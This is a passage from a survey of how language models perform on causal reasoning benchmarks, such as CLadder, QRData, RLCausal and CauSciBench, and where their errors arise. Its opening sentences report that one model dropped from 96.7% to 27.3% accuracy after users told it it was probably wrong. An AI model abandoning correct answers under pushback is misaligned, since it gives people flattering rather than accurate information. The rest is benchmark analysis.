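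Pushing back on a model's answer could affect accuracy more than the level of the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on interventions fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after follow-up messages told it that it was probably wrong and should think again. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.2%, because it corrected all of its mistakes and changed only a fifth of its correct answers.

The counterfactual level has about 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of up to ten points. The scores are precise enough to show that most of the models did worse on counterfactuals than on interventions, but not to rank models with similar scores.

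### When an association question needs a causal model

A question's level on Pearl's ladder does not always indicate how hard it is. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked only association-level questions and still found large differences between models. They gave four models the same problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment.

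Each problem described a collider, which is a variable with two separate causes. In one problem, an imaginary society is more socially mobile if its people live in cities, and also if they have little interest in religion. Participants learned the state of some variables and rated the likelihood of another from 0 to 100. Every question was about inferring one variable from observations of others, with no interventions.

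The hardest part is a pattern called explaining away. Suppose each of two causes is present half the time, independently of the other, and the effect occurs whenever at least one is present. If we observe the effect, three combinations are equally likely: both causes, only the first, or only the second. The first cause is present in two of the three, so its probability is 2/3. If we then learn the second cause is present, only two combinations remain, and the probability of the first drops to 1/2. If we instead learn the second is absent, the probability of the first rises to 1.

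GPT-4o showed this pattern most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students, who showed it only weakly. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. They also treated the two causes as related before anyone had observed the effect, as the students did to a lesser extent. A system that had learned only that the two causes and the effect tend to occur together would answer this way.

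Dettki and colleagues then fitted a probability model of the collider to each set of ratings to measure how consistent the ratings were with correct reasoning. The correlation with the fitted model was higher for Claude (0.89) and GPT-4o (0.88) than for the students (0.78), and lower for GPT-3.5 (0.73) and Gemini Pro (0.67). All four language models relied more than the students did on prior knowledge of the subject, for example by treating one of the two causes as much stronger than the other.

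Someone with a large table of societies could answer all of these questions by counting. The participants had only a causal story, so they had to work out from it which observations should go together. A question at the lowest level of the ladder can therefore still require causal reasoning, which is one reason association scores are not always high.

### How regular the decline is

| Test | Association to intervention | Intervention to counterfactuals |
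|---|---|---|
| CaLM, GPT-4 | Little change | Falls, mostly on calculated probabilities |
| CLadder, five small models | Rises by 11 points | Falls by 6 points |
| CLadder, Llama-3-8B | At chance | At chance |
| METER | Not tested | Falls by 9 to 10 points for the best models |
| CausalT3 | Falls for three models, rises for two | Falls for all five |

Scores usually fall from intervention to counterfactuals. Differences in answer format exaggerate the drop in CaLM and CausalT3, but METER found it using the same passages and number of options for both kinds of question. The drop isn't universal, and the order can reverse when a question supplies the full causal model.

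Scores show no such regular pattern between association and intervention, the step that matters most for the gap between statistical and causal questions. Where models do worse on interventions, the questions often differ in other ways too. GPT-4's 32-point gap in QRData is therefore unlikely to come simply from moving up one level of the ladder. The tests above also give models the relevant facts in a few sentences, so they leave out the extra work of handling data files that QRData and CausalDS require.

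## Whether the causal reasoning or the calculation fails

A model can lose the mark on a causal question at several points, from misreading what is asked to multiplying wrongly. Take the director's question about treating everybody, in the hospital where doctors favoured the sickest patients:

| Step | In the hospital | A possible mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise what is asked | The recovery rate if everyone got the treatment | Reporting the rate among patients who got it | 58% |
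| Choose a causal structure | Severity influences treatment and recovery | Taking severity for a result of treatment, and so not adjusting for it | 58% |
| Decide whether the quantity is identifiable | Yes, because the hospital recorded severity | Declining to answer | None |
| Derive the formula | Weight each group by its share of all patients | Weighting by its share of treated patients | 58% |
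| Calculate | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70 | An arithmetic slip | Anything |

Three mistakes lead to 58%, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. A statistical question about the same patients doesn't require a causal structure or a decision about identifiability. If models fail mostly at those two steps, the score gap reflects something specific to causal questions. The gap may only reflect the longer calculations in causal questions if models fail mostly at the formula or the arithmetic.

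### Calculating with a complete causal model

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, did the first three steps for the model and tested it on the last two. Each question in their dataset, RLCausal, describes ten variables that can be 0 or 1, the arrows between them, and the probability of each value given the variable's direct causes. The model must work out the probabilities for one variable after observing another (association), after setting another (intervention), or after observing one and then setting one (counterfactual). The wording makes clear which of these applies. An answer must be within 0.01 of the true probability, so random guesses would be right only about 3% of the time.

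When the prompt gives a complete causal model, questions about association take more work to answer than questions about intervention. We can see why by describing the hospital by its rules instead of its patient counts: half the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

To find the recovery rate if everyone got the treatment, we fix the treatment and average over severity, which gives the 70%. This calculation doesn't depend on the doctors' habits.

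To find the recovery rate among patients whom we observe to be treated, we first have to work backwards from the treatment to the probable severity:

P(severe | treated) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Only then can we average over severity, with weights of 0.80 and 0.20, to get the 58%.

The order was reversed for the table of patients, where counting gave the 58% but the 70% needed an adjustment. In a graph of ten variables, working backwards can mean updating the probabilities of many causes at once, while an intervention cuts the arrows into the variable being set. Lu and colleagues note that the usual order would return if their intervention questions also included an observation.

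They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model family from 2024, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models reasoned in words and could not run code. In the main results, Lu and colleagues kept only questions where the observation or intervention noticeably changes the answer, because a model could get the others right while ignoring it. Another model, o4-mini, read 80 solutions of each type and looked for errors of derivation, such as a misused probability rule or an unjustified assumption. The table gives accuracy before any extra training, with the share of solutions containing a derivation error in brackets, both in percent:

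| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.2 (85) | 16.5 (80) | 3.7 (93) |
| 7B | 18.6 (68) | 51.0 (40) | 7.3 (94) |
| 32B | 58.7 (29) | 89.4 (5) | 11.0 (84) |

The largest model scored 31 points higher on questions about interventions than on questions about associations. GPT-4's gap in QRData was slightly larger, but in the opposite direction. So once a model has the causal structure, the formula for an intervention is not especially hard for it.

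Within each question type, accuracy fell sharply as the calculation got longer. On intervention questions, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 99.9% with at most two relevant variables to 52.0% with five or more. On association questions, it fell from 88.5% with up to three relevant variables to 22.7% with seven or more. This pattern is consistent with each extra step adding a chance of error.

### Mistaking an intervention for an observation

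One of the derivation errors that Lu and colleagues looked for, treating a value that someone set as one they merely observed, is specific to causation. They don't report how often it occurred. But the 32B model made derivation errors of any kind in only 5% of its solutions to intervention questions, so this confusion can hardly explain many of its mistakes. It could explain more of the smaller models' mistakes. The figures are approximate because o4-mini judged the derivation errors, and one of the researchers checked 30 of its verdicts and agreed with 25.

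A solution by the 3B model shows how hard it can be to attribute a wrong answer to a single step. The task was to find the distribution of a variable, v2, after someone sets v8 to 1. In this graph v8 is the only direct cause of v2, so the prompt already gives the answer, which is that v2 is 0 with probability 0.97 and 1 with probability 0.03. The model instead multiplied these figures by the probability that v8 would have been 1 without the intervention, as if v8 had been observed rather than set. It also considered only one value of a third variable, used an invalid formula for the sum, and got one of the multiplications wrong. Its answer was 0.33 and 0.31, which don't add up to 1.

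Lu and colleagues correctly list the confusion of intervention with observation as one of the model's errors. But no other variable influences both v8 and v2, so observing v8 and setting it lead to the same 0.97. A model that made only this causal mistake and calculated correctly would still have got the question right.

### Why counterfactuals stayed hard

Models of every size scored poorly on counterfactual questions. The standard method for these questions uses a twin network, which has one copy of each variable for the actual world and another for the hypothetical one. Both copies share the same hidden factors. The observation goes into the first copy and the intervention into the second. In the solutions that Lu and colleagues read, no model tried to build such a network or infer the hidden factors. Adding instructions for the method to the prompt and then training the models made little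 difference.

These are failures to find or follow the right procedure, so better arithmetic would not fix them. They are also easy to miss in an overall score. After reinforcement learning, the 32B model scored 73.3% on all 8,000 counterfactual test questions, but 16.4% on the 712 that were sensitive to the observation and intervention.

Lu and colleagues also tried 790 simpler counterfactual questions from CLadder, with three or four variables and no randomness in how causes produce effects. The 32B model got 99.0% of these right without extra training. In their example, a made-up rule says that a room is dark if someone blows out the candle or if the candle has wax. The question is whether the room would be dark if nobody blew out the candle, given that it has no wax, and the answer is no. The observation supplies the missing value directly, so this too is close to an intervention question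 in counterfactual wording. The contrast suggests that the models fail at working backwards to a hidden state and then carrying its probabilities into the hypothetical world, since they can handle the hypothetical part by itself.

### What training changed

Lu and colleagues trained the models on 8,000 questions of one type at a time, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to give the correct probabilities immediately, with no written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning, and a program rewarded it mainly for a correct final answer. These are the accuracies in percent when the training and test questions were of the same type:

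| Model | Training | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Supervised | 36.0 | 56.4 | 10.7 |
| 3B | Reinforcement | 26.3 | 50.0 | 7.0 |
| 7B | Supervised | 40.4 | 58.2 | 15.3 |
| 7B | Reinforcement | 57.4 | 90.4 | 13.6 |
| 32B | Supervised | 48.0 | 69.8 | 18.1 |
| 32B | Reinforcement | 78.0 | 97.4 | 16.4 |

Reinforcement learning worked well when a model could already reach some correct answers by reasoning. It raised the 7B model's score on interventions from 51.0% to 90.4%. The 3B model seldom succeeded when it reasoned in steps, and after training it mostly stopped doing so. The share of its intervention solutions that didn't explicitly sum over other variables rose from 36% to 80%. Four times as much training barely helped. On counterfactuals, where correct solutions were rare at every model size, reinforcement learning added only three to six points.

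The 32B model scored lower on associations and interventions after supervised fine-tuning than it did without training, because the fine-tuned model answered without reasoning. To check how much the reasoning contributed, Lu and colleagues collected correct worked solutions from the 7B model and trained it to imitate them. That version scored 75.8% on interventions, compared with 58.2% for the model trained on answers alone and 90.4% for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

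A model's scores on question types it was *not* trained on are better evidence of what it had been missing. After reinforcement learning on association questions alone, the 7B model scored 87.5% on interventions, nearly as high as after training on interventions. The 32B model scored 97.5% on interventions after training on associations and 97.4% after training on interventions. So on intervention questions, these models mostly lacked skill with probabilities, which statistical questions need too. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. Training on interventions raised the 7B model's score on associations to 39.7%, compared with 57.4% after training on associations, as one would expect if the association questions include an extra operation.

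Training also changed how the models added up probabilities. A single formula that sums over six unknown yes-or-no variables has 2⁶ = 64 terms, each a product of several numbers. Summing over one or two variables at a time gives shorter sums. On the intervention questions with the most relevant variables, the 7B model used this method in 40% of its solutions before reinforcement learning and in 98% afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 59%.

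Lu and colleagues also credit the training with reducing derivation errors. On interventions, the share of the 7B model's solutions with such errors fell from 40% to 16%. On associations, however, the 32B model's share barely changed (29% before, 28% after), even though its accuracy rose by 19 points. With only 80 solutions per type, a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Still, much of the 32B model's gain probably came from organising its calculations better and making fewer mistakes in carrying them out.

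### Whether running code helps

If calculation is the main problem, letting a model run code should fix most of it. *Ice Cream Doesn’t Cause Drowning* tests this with CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 questions, each with its own dataset of more than 500 simulated cases. The questions cover 15 kinds of mistake, grouped into six categories. In direct prompting, the model answers from the raw data without tools. In code-assisted prompting, it writes a program to analyse the data and answers after seeing the output.

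GPT-4o marks the answers using a scoring guide that gives points for dealing with the pitfall. For Simpson's paradox, full marks require the model to mention the confounder, report the effect within each group and explain that the overall figure is misleading. Three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 of the answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points.

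The first two columns of results below show the published scores for the ten models, averaged by category. The last two cover the five models with the highest direct scores (o4-mini, DeepSeek-chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). All figures are percentages of the available points.

| Category | All ten, direct | All ten, code | Top five, direct | Top five, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
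| Confounding and selection | 20.7 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 43.6 |
| Interventions and experiments | 38.0 | 33.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 10.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Effects through intermediate steps | 37.8 | 33.4 | 50.4 | 46.1 |
| Causal discovery | 15.2 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| Applying results to other populations | 16.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 | 41.9 |

Code helped a lot with confounding and with applying results to other populations. For the stronger models, it made almost no difference to scores on counterfactuals or causal discovery, and scores on effects through intermediate steps went down. These category scores don't support the paper's summary, which describes "substantial gains across every task".

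It makes sense that code helps with confounding, because the reversal is plain once a program prints the recovery rate for each age group. A program that compares two columns doesn't indicate which one causes the other. The poor results on interventions and intermediate steps may be partly a coding problem, because programs failed most often in those two categories. Some of the small models wrote so much faulty code that they did better without it. Mistral-7B's average fell from 14.4% to 7.7% with code. When the models with the most errors were allowed to debug their code once, their scores rose only to about what they had been without code.

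The questions also differ in how many hints they give. The easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. With direct prompting, the top five models averaged 45% on the easiest version and 12% on the hardest. With code, they averaged 51% and 22%, so code didn't remove the need for hints about what to look for. However, the drop exaggerates how hard it is to notice the problem. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox also asks for adjusted rates, confidence intervals and a statement on whether the paradox is present. A model that adjusts correctly on the hardest version but answers briefly may lose points for omitting these details, even though that version doesn't ask for them.

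Models can also get a causal question wrong because of a statistical mistake. In a separate illustration, the researchers gave several models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the data showed bias in favour of men. Every model answered incorrectly. Some took the difference in success rates as a sign of bias, and others explained it by Simpson's paradox. The differences within disciplines were small enough to be chance, after allowing for the number of disciplines compared. The models left out a significance test, which is part of ordinary statistics.

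### Marking the design apart from the estimate

In published research, an analyst usually has to decide how to isolate an effect before calculating anything. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* scores this decision separately from the calculation. It has 174 questions on 139 real datasets, from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, a model has to name the research design, the causal quantity, the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for, and then give an estimate with a standard error.

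One question is whether voting in a November election makes people more likely to vote again in January. Comparing voters with non-voters won't answer it, because people who care about politics vote more often in both. But the researchers behind the original study had sent some households a mailing that encouraged them to vote, and had chosen those households at random. If the mailing affected turnout in January only by getting people to vote in November, it can serve as an instrument. With a binary instrument, the formula is

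effect = (effect of the mailing on January turnout) / (effect of the mailing on November turnout)

Suppose the mailing raised turnout by 10 percentage points in November and by 3 in January (invented numbers). Then voting in November raised the probability of voting in January by 3/10, or 30 percentage points, among people whom the mailing got to vote. The division is trivial, but it is hard to see that the mailing column makes this estimate possible.

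The benchmark's developers tested GPT-5.3, which could reason at length and run Python. It named the right design for 81% of the questions, the right outcome for 96%, the right treatment for 87% and acceptable adjustment variables for 71%. Every part of the specification was right for only 38%. The results vary widely by design (the table omits a single question about a randomised trial):

| Design | How it isolates the effect | Questions | Design right (%) | All parts right (%) | Median error of estimate (%) |
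|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 94.0 | 59.7 | 9.7 |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cutoff for treatment | 44 | 95.5 | 11.4 | 21.0 |
| Instrumental variable | Uses something that affects the outcome only through the treatment | 22 | 86.4 | 36.4 | 50.1 |
| Conditional exogeneity | Adjusts for recorded confounders | 40 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |

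Some of the errors are clearly in the causal reasoning. One study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's views on gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, since that is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and outcome but not the instrument, and adjusted for recorded variables instead. On two questions about parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, it didn't adjust for any variables, although the reference design adjusts for several earlier characteristics of each country, such as foreign aid and trade.

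But the drop from 81% to 38% overstates how often the causal reasoning failed. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the quantity a "local average treatment effect", the name for an instrument's effect on the people it influences, when the answer key had "conditional average treatment effect". Some economists use the first term for both, and the name doesn't change the estimate. If all 44 wrong names for the causal quantity across the whole benchmark counted as right, at most 63% of the specifications would be fully correct, and the rest would still have some other mistake.

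Another 24 errors come from a single study, the infant health programme that also appears in QRData. GPT-5.3 classified it as a randomised trial, but the answer key requires adjusting for 25 characteristics of the children and mothers. The developers suggest that the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. GPT-5.3 may also have recognised the study, which was originally a randomised trial. The version used for teaching leaves out part of the treated group to make the two groups differ. Without these 24 questions, GPT-5.3 would have named the right design 94% of the time.

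The estimates were often reasonable even when the specification was marked wrong. In 83% of cases, the estimate fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the reference answer. Since only 38% of the specifications were fully right, at least 45% of the questions had a faulty specification but an estimate inside that interval. For the questions that required adjustment, the design was usually wrong, but the median error was only 4%.

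An estimate can easily fall inside a wide interval, and the estimates look worse by stricter measures. The median error was 13.5%, so more than half would have failed the 3% margin that Liu and colleagues used for QRData. In about a fifth of cases, GPT-5.3's answer differed from the reference answer on whether the effect was distinguishable from zero, though the two showed clear effects in opposite directions in only two cases. The benchmark also accepts only one design per question, while different analysts could defend different choices for the same data. The developers conclude that the bottleneck is the details of the design, not the computation. That is true by construction for the specification scores. For the estimates, the share of the error that comes from the design will be unknown until someone separately reports their accuracy when the design is right.

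### Choosing a method and control variables

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more models in *CauSciBench*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They used over 300 questions from published research, QRData and simulations. The original QRData questions often named the method and the causal quantity, so the team reworded them to remove those names.

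Choosing a method was much harder with data from real research. GPT-5-mini's F1 score on this task, averaged over four prompt styles, was 82 out of 100 for both the QRData questions and the simulated ones, but 54 for the real studies. Real studies have more variables, messier data and more complicated designs, so the drop may come from trouble with both the causal structure and the data files.

On the real studies, four OpenAI models scored as follows. The last three columns give the percentage of variables chosen correctly:

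| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment | Outcome | Control variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9 | 83.9 | 92.6 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 51.9 |

All four models usually understood what the question was about, since they picked the right outcome over 90% of the time and the right treatment about 80% of the time. The stronger models were far better than the weaker ones at choosing a method, but hardly better at choosing what to adjust for. In the hospital example, that choice determined whether the answer was 58% or 70%.

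Models often fell back on ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. One question is how much an extra year of education raises earnings. A line fitted to wages and education would include the effect of anything, such as family background, that leads people both to study longer and to earn more. The reference answer instead uses whether there was a four-year college in the person's county as an instrument, and finds an effect of 0.132 on the logarithm of wages, or about 14% per year of education. The published summary of *CauSciBench* describes such defaults as choosing methods that capture correlation rather than causation. That is fair in this example, but not always, because least squares estimates a causal effect when the regression includes the right control variables and has a suitable form.

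o3 also failed to produce working code more than half the time with two of the prompting styles that call for more reasoning. Acharya and colleagues therefore treat building the causal model and computing the result as separate requirements, and note that current tools tend to handle only one.

### Which failures could produce the gap

The evidence that models fail at calculation and the evidence that they fail at causal set-up come from different working conditions. RLCausal gave small models the causal structure and no code, so nearly all their mistakes had to be in deriving and calculating. GPT-5.3 had code and an unfamiliar dataset, so it could use code for the arithmetic but had to choose the design. The conditions behind GPT-4's 32-point gap in QRData were more like GPT-5.3's, because GPT-4 had a code interpreter. Adding the interpreter had raised its statistical score by 54 points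 and its causal score by only 4, so arithmetic slips are a poor explanation of the gap.

Errors in choosing a causal structure explain the gap better, though not completely. They explain wrong answers well on the causal discovery questions, where the structure is the answer, but less well where QRData's description already lists the confounders, as it does for the infant health file. There, the model still has to pick an estimation method, write working code and get within 3% of the reference answer, and it can fail at any of these even if it understands the causal problem.

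*CausalReasoningBenchmark* and *CauSciBench* also lack a comparison with statistics, because neither includes questions about choosing the right statistical test for a messy file. The Dutch grant data suggest that models can make mistakes there too. If they chose tests as badly as they choose control variables, the difficulty would lie in planning any analysis without instructions rather than in causation. Giving GPT-5.3 the reference design for each question and asking only for the estimate would help separate design errors from calculation errors. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* already contains the designs and code needed for this experiment.

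## Whether models use the evidence given or recall known causes

A model can correctly identify that altitude affects temperature, rather than the reverse, without using any measurements. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables and asked which one causes the other. The models identified the correct direction for up to 97% of the pairs.

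The pairs came from the Tübingen dataset, which researchers use to test whether algorithms can work out causal direction from measurements. The models received only the names but still did better than the traditional statistical methods. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues repeated the test in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) and got 96% for GPT-4, 89% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for GPT-3.

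These results show that models can recall many causal relationships when asked. That is useful, since data often can't settle which of two variables causes the other. But the models were given no data, so the results don't measure whether they can infer a cause from evidence. Their training data may also have included the answers. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) cites a test in which GPT-4, given part of the Tübingen table, reproduced 61% of the rest.

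Recalling known causes can also lower a model's causal score. If a usually helpful drug harmed the patients in a data file, a model that answers from memory will get the question wrong. Most tests can't detect this, because their correct answers agree with what people already believe.

### QRData with the data withheld

Liu and colleagues noticed that the low causal scores in QRData seemed to contradict results like Kıcıman's. They suspected that the data files were getting in the way, so they gave three models the multiple-choice causal questions again without the files. Random guessing would have scored 35.7%. The models' accuracies, in percent:

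| Model | With the data | Without the data | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7 | 60.0 | +9.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 45.4 | 48.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.1 | 25.3 | −9.8 |

GPT-4 got 104 of the 205 questions right with the data and 123 without it. Corrected for guessing, its score was 23% with the data and 38% without. If it had ignored the data on these questions and kept its numerical answers, its overall causal score would have been 54% instead of 47%, and its raw gap between statistical and causal questions would have been 25 points instead of 32.

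Liu and colleagues conclude that models have causal knowledge but can hardly combine it with data. GPT-4's result fits this, but the evidence that data make models worse is weak. Gemini-Pro gained only seven questions, and GPT-3.5 lost about as much as GPT-4 gained. GPT-4's nine-point gain has a margin of error of about ten points if its two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, though the true margin may be smaller because the questions were the same both times.

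Some of GPT-4's gain may have little to do with medical or climate knowledge, because "no causal relationship" is the right answer to half of the three-option pain questions. A model without data may choose that option by default, while a model that finds a correlation in the file may tend to pick a cause.

The question about radiculopathy, the nerve-root problem, shows how the data can lead to a wrong answer. It concerns a problem on the right side at one level of the lower spine (R L5) and another on the left side at a different level (L L1). GPT-4 compared two conditional probabilities:

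P(L L1 | R L5) ≈ 0.0075

P(R L5 | L L1) ≈ 0.4122

Since the second figure was much higher, it concluded that L L1 causes R L5.

But the same figures can arise when the conditions are completely unrelated. Suppose that 4,122 of 10,000 patients have R L5 and 75 have L L1. If the conditions are independent, about 31 patients will have both, because 41% of any group of patients has R L5. Those 31 are 41% of the patients with L L1 and 0.75% of the patients with R L5, which are GPT-4's two figures. (The patient numbers are invented, but GPT-4's figures do imply that R L5 is about 55 times as common as L L1.)

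To find out whether the conditions were associated, GPT-4 should have compared the 41% with the share of *all* patients who had R L5. Even an association would not have shown which condition caused the other, or whether something else caused both.

Without the file, GPT-4 answered correctly, reasoning that one problem was unlikely to cause the other because they were on opposite sides of the body and at different levels. So it had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it when it had the file's columns to analyze. Liu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and attributed 44% to recalling the wrong method and only 6% to calculation errors. The 44% includes cases where the model used a statistical method for a causal question.

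Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, found a similar problem in a setting where there was nothing to recall. Xun trained small models from scratch on numerical records from simulated worlds. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated although raising X would increase Y. The model saw four records and had to predict Y for different settings of X:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
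|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Errors are understandable when a model sees only observations, because the true effect can't be determined from them. Errors on the mixed prompts are more informative, because those prompts also contained evidence from interventions. When Xun deleted the observations from such prompts, the same model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations didn't produce the same improvement. These models are tiny and weren't trained on ordinary text, so the result may not apply to GPT-4. But it shows that a model can follow a misleading correlation even when it is able to use better evidence.

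### Familiar, shuffled and meaningless names

If models only recall causes, they should fail when the variables have meaningless names. Kasetty and colleagues tested this with causal graphs of two or three variables. The prompt lists the arrows, for example that altitude causes temperature, and describes an intervention that sets one variable to a fixed value. The model has to decide whether one variable still affects another. In this example, altitude no longer affects temperature if someone fixes the temperature. An answer counts only if the model also interpreted the original graph correctly.

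The researchers used random letters, real cause-and-effect pairs from the Tübingen dataset, and shuffled names from the same dataset, which produce claims such as "altitude causes horsepower". These are the average accuracies over the eight combinations of graph and intervention, in percent:

| Model | Random letters | Real pairs | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5 | 65.4 | 64.3 |
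| GPT-4 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 91.6 | 89.1 |

GPT-4-turbo was nearly perfect when the variables were labelled with random letters, which left it no facts to recall. This is good evidence against the strict form of the causal parrots argument, although the task is easy, with at most three variables and every causal link stated.

Real names lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by 13 points. Recalling familiar causes may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because shuffled names lowered accuracy just as much. Perhaps any meaningful name brings in outside associations that interfere with following the arrows in the prompt.

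Kasetty and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the intervention breaks a familiar relation, so that a model reciting facts would answer wrongly. Accuracy was about the same as with the other names, so they found no sign that GPT models relied purely on memorised relations. But they drew only fifteen sets of names per condition and could have missed a moderate effect.

Results were worse when Yu and Zhou replaced CLadder's familiar names with symbols. On questions about interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points for nine models with 70 to 671 billion parameters, nearly as much as for the five small ones. The losses were largest on topics where people have strong beliefs about the cause, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). On questions about water, accuracy rose by 9 points without the names.

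CLadder also has questions with invented words as names, and replacing those words with symbols made almost no difference, so the symbols themselves don't seem to be the problem. So the models had been getting some answers right by recalling known causes, such as that smoking causes cancer, rather than by working through the probabilities in the question.

Yu and Zhou's conclusion that there is little evidence of structural causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone seems too strong. Their models had to answer yes or no immediately, and without working through the calculation first, a model may only be able to use what it already knows. They also report drops of 30 and 18 points for the larger models on CRASS and e-CARE, two tests of everyday causes, but in those tests they replaced every noun. A question about dropping a glass on a stone floor would become one about dropping X1 on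 X2, which a person couldn't answer either.

### Questions newer than the training data

Using articles published after a model's training data ends also makes recall harder. Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe 2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended in August 2023 at the latest. They used GPT-3.5 to write the questions, which come with a short background passage, and to invent false causes and effects as wrong options for the hard version.

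The table compares the results with three existing tests, in percent:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (text from before 2011) | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE (text from before 2020) | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet (written by ChatGPT) | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe 2024, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe 2024, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

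Chi and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the newness of the text.

The new questions may simply be harder, though. The easy and hard versions use the same articles, yet their scores differ by five to seven points, so how the questions are written affects scores. Scores also don't fall steadily as the text gets newer, since three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

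Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the text was new by measuring how improbable the least likely words in a passage are under a model. Lower values should indicate more familiar text, but Chi and colleagues treat them as a sign of newer text. If the lower values for CausalProbe mean anything, they suggest that its text was familiar to the models. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models weren't trained on these articles.

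Claude 3 Opus got 69% right even on the hard version. It can't have memorised those articles, so it must have used the passage, general knowledge of similar events, or both.

Other studies suggest that how often a model has seen a fact matters more than whether it has seen it at all. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* found that models were more accurate on causal relations that appear more often in their training text, and less confident about a correct relation if the text often reversed cause and effect. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no benefit from the mere presence of a causal text in the training data, and notes that reliable memorisation takes a hundred or more repetitions.

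Recall may also affect results on QRData. Liu and colleagues tested GPT models and Llama 2 and concluded that the benchmark was unlikely to have been in the models' training data. But a model can learn the fact behind a question without having seen the question itself. QRData's 50 questions about protein signals come from a well-known 2005 study by Sachs and colleagues. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether models could name the variables in standard causal datasets and found that they recalled those from the Sachs study far better than those from the other datasets.

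### Findings from economics and finance

Some causal facts hold in one place but not another, so recalling them is not enough. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. Each item describes a setting, a treatment and an outcome, such as a minimum wage increase during a regional recession and its effect on employment. The model must predict whether the study reported a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no significant effect.

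The best models score about 84% on economics and 83% on finance. Much of this accuracy seems to come from what models already expect a treatment to do. On 273 of the questions, 19 models averaged 68% without any description of the setting and 74% with one. A model that relies on what usually causes what will tend to expect an effect. On average, models gave the right answer for only 19% of the findings with no significant effect, compared with 78% for positive effects.

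Lee and colleagues then added a finding from a related study to the prompt. Someone might learn, for example, that a higher subsidy raised insurance take-up in a Chinese province, and then have to predict the effect in a different insurance scheme. The average accuracies of 19 models, in percent:

| Extra information | Studies agree (291 pairs) | Studies disagree (124 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 55.8 |
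| An unrelated finding | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| The related finding | 87.7 | 44.3 |

Here the models gave the evidence too much weight. The related finding helped when the two studies agreed and hurt when they disagreed, so overall accuracy stayed at about 75%. Copying the related finding every time would have scored 70%. Relying on it is therefore reasonable on average, but a model that accounted for the differences between the settings would identify the exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to doing this, with 81% accuracy on the pairs that disagreed.

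Memorising the papers doesn't seem to explain the scores. Models that could recall a paper's bibliographic details were not reliably better at predicting its findings. On papers published after the training data ended, average accuracy fell by 5 points for closed models and rose by 1 point for open ones. These changes are much smaller than the drop on CausalProbe, which is another reason to doubt that newness alone caused that drop.

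### When using background knowledge is legitimate

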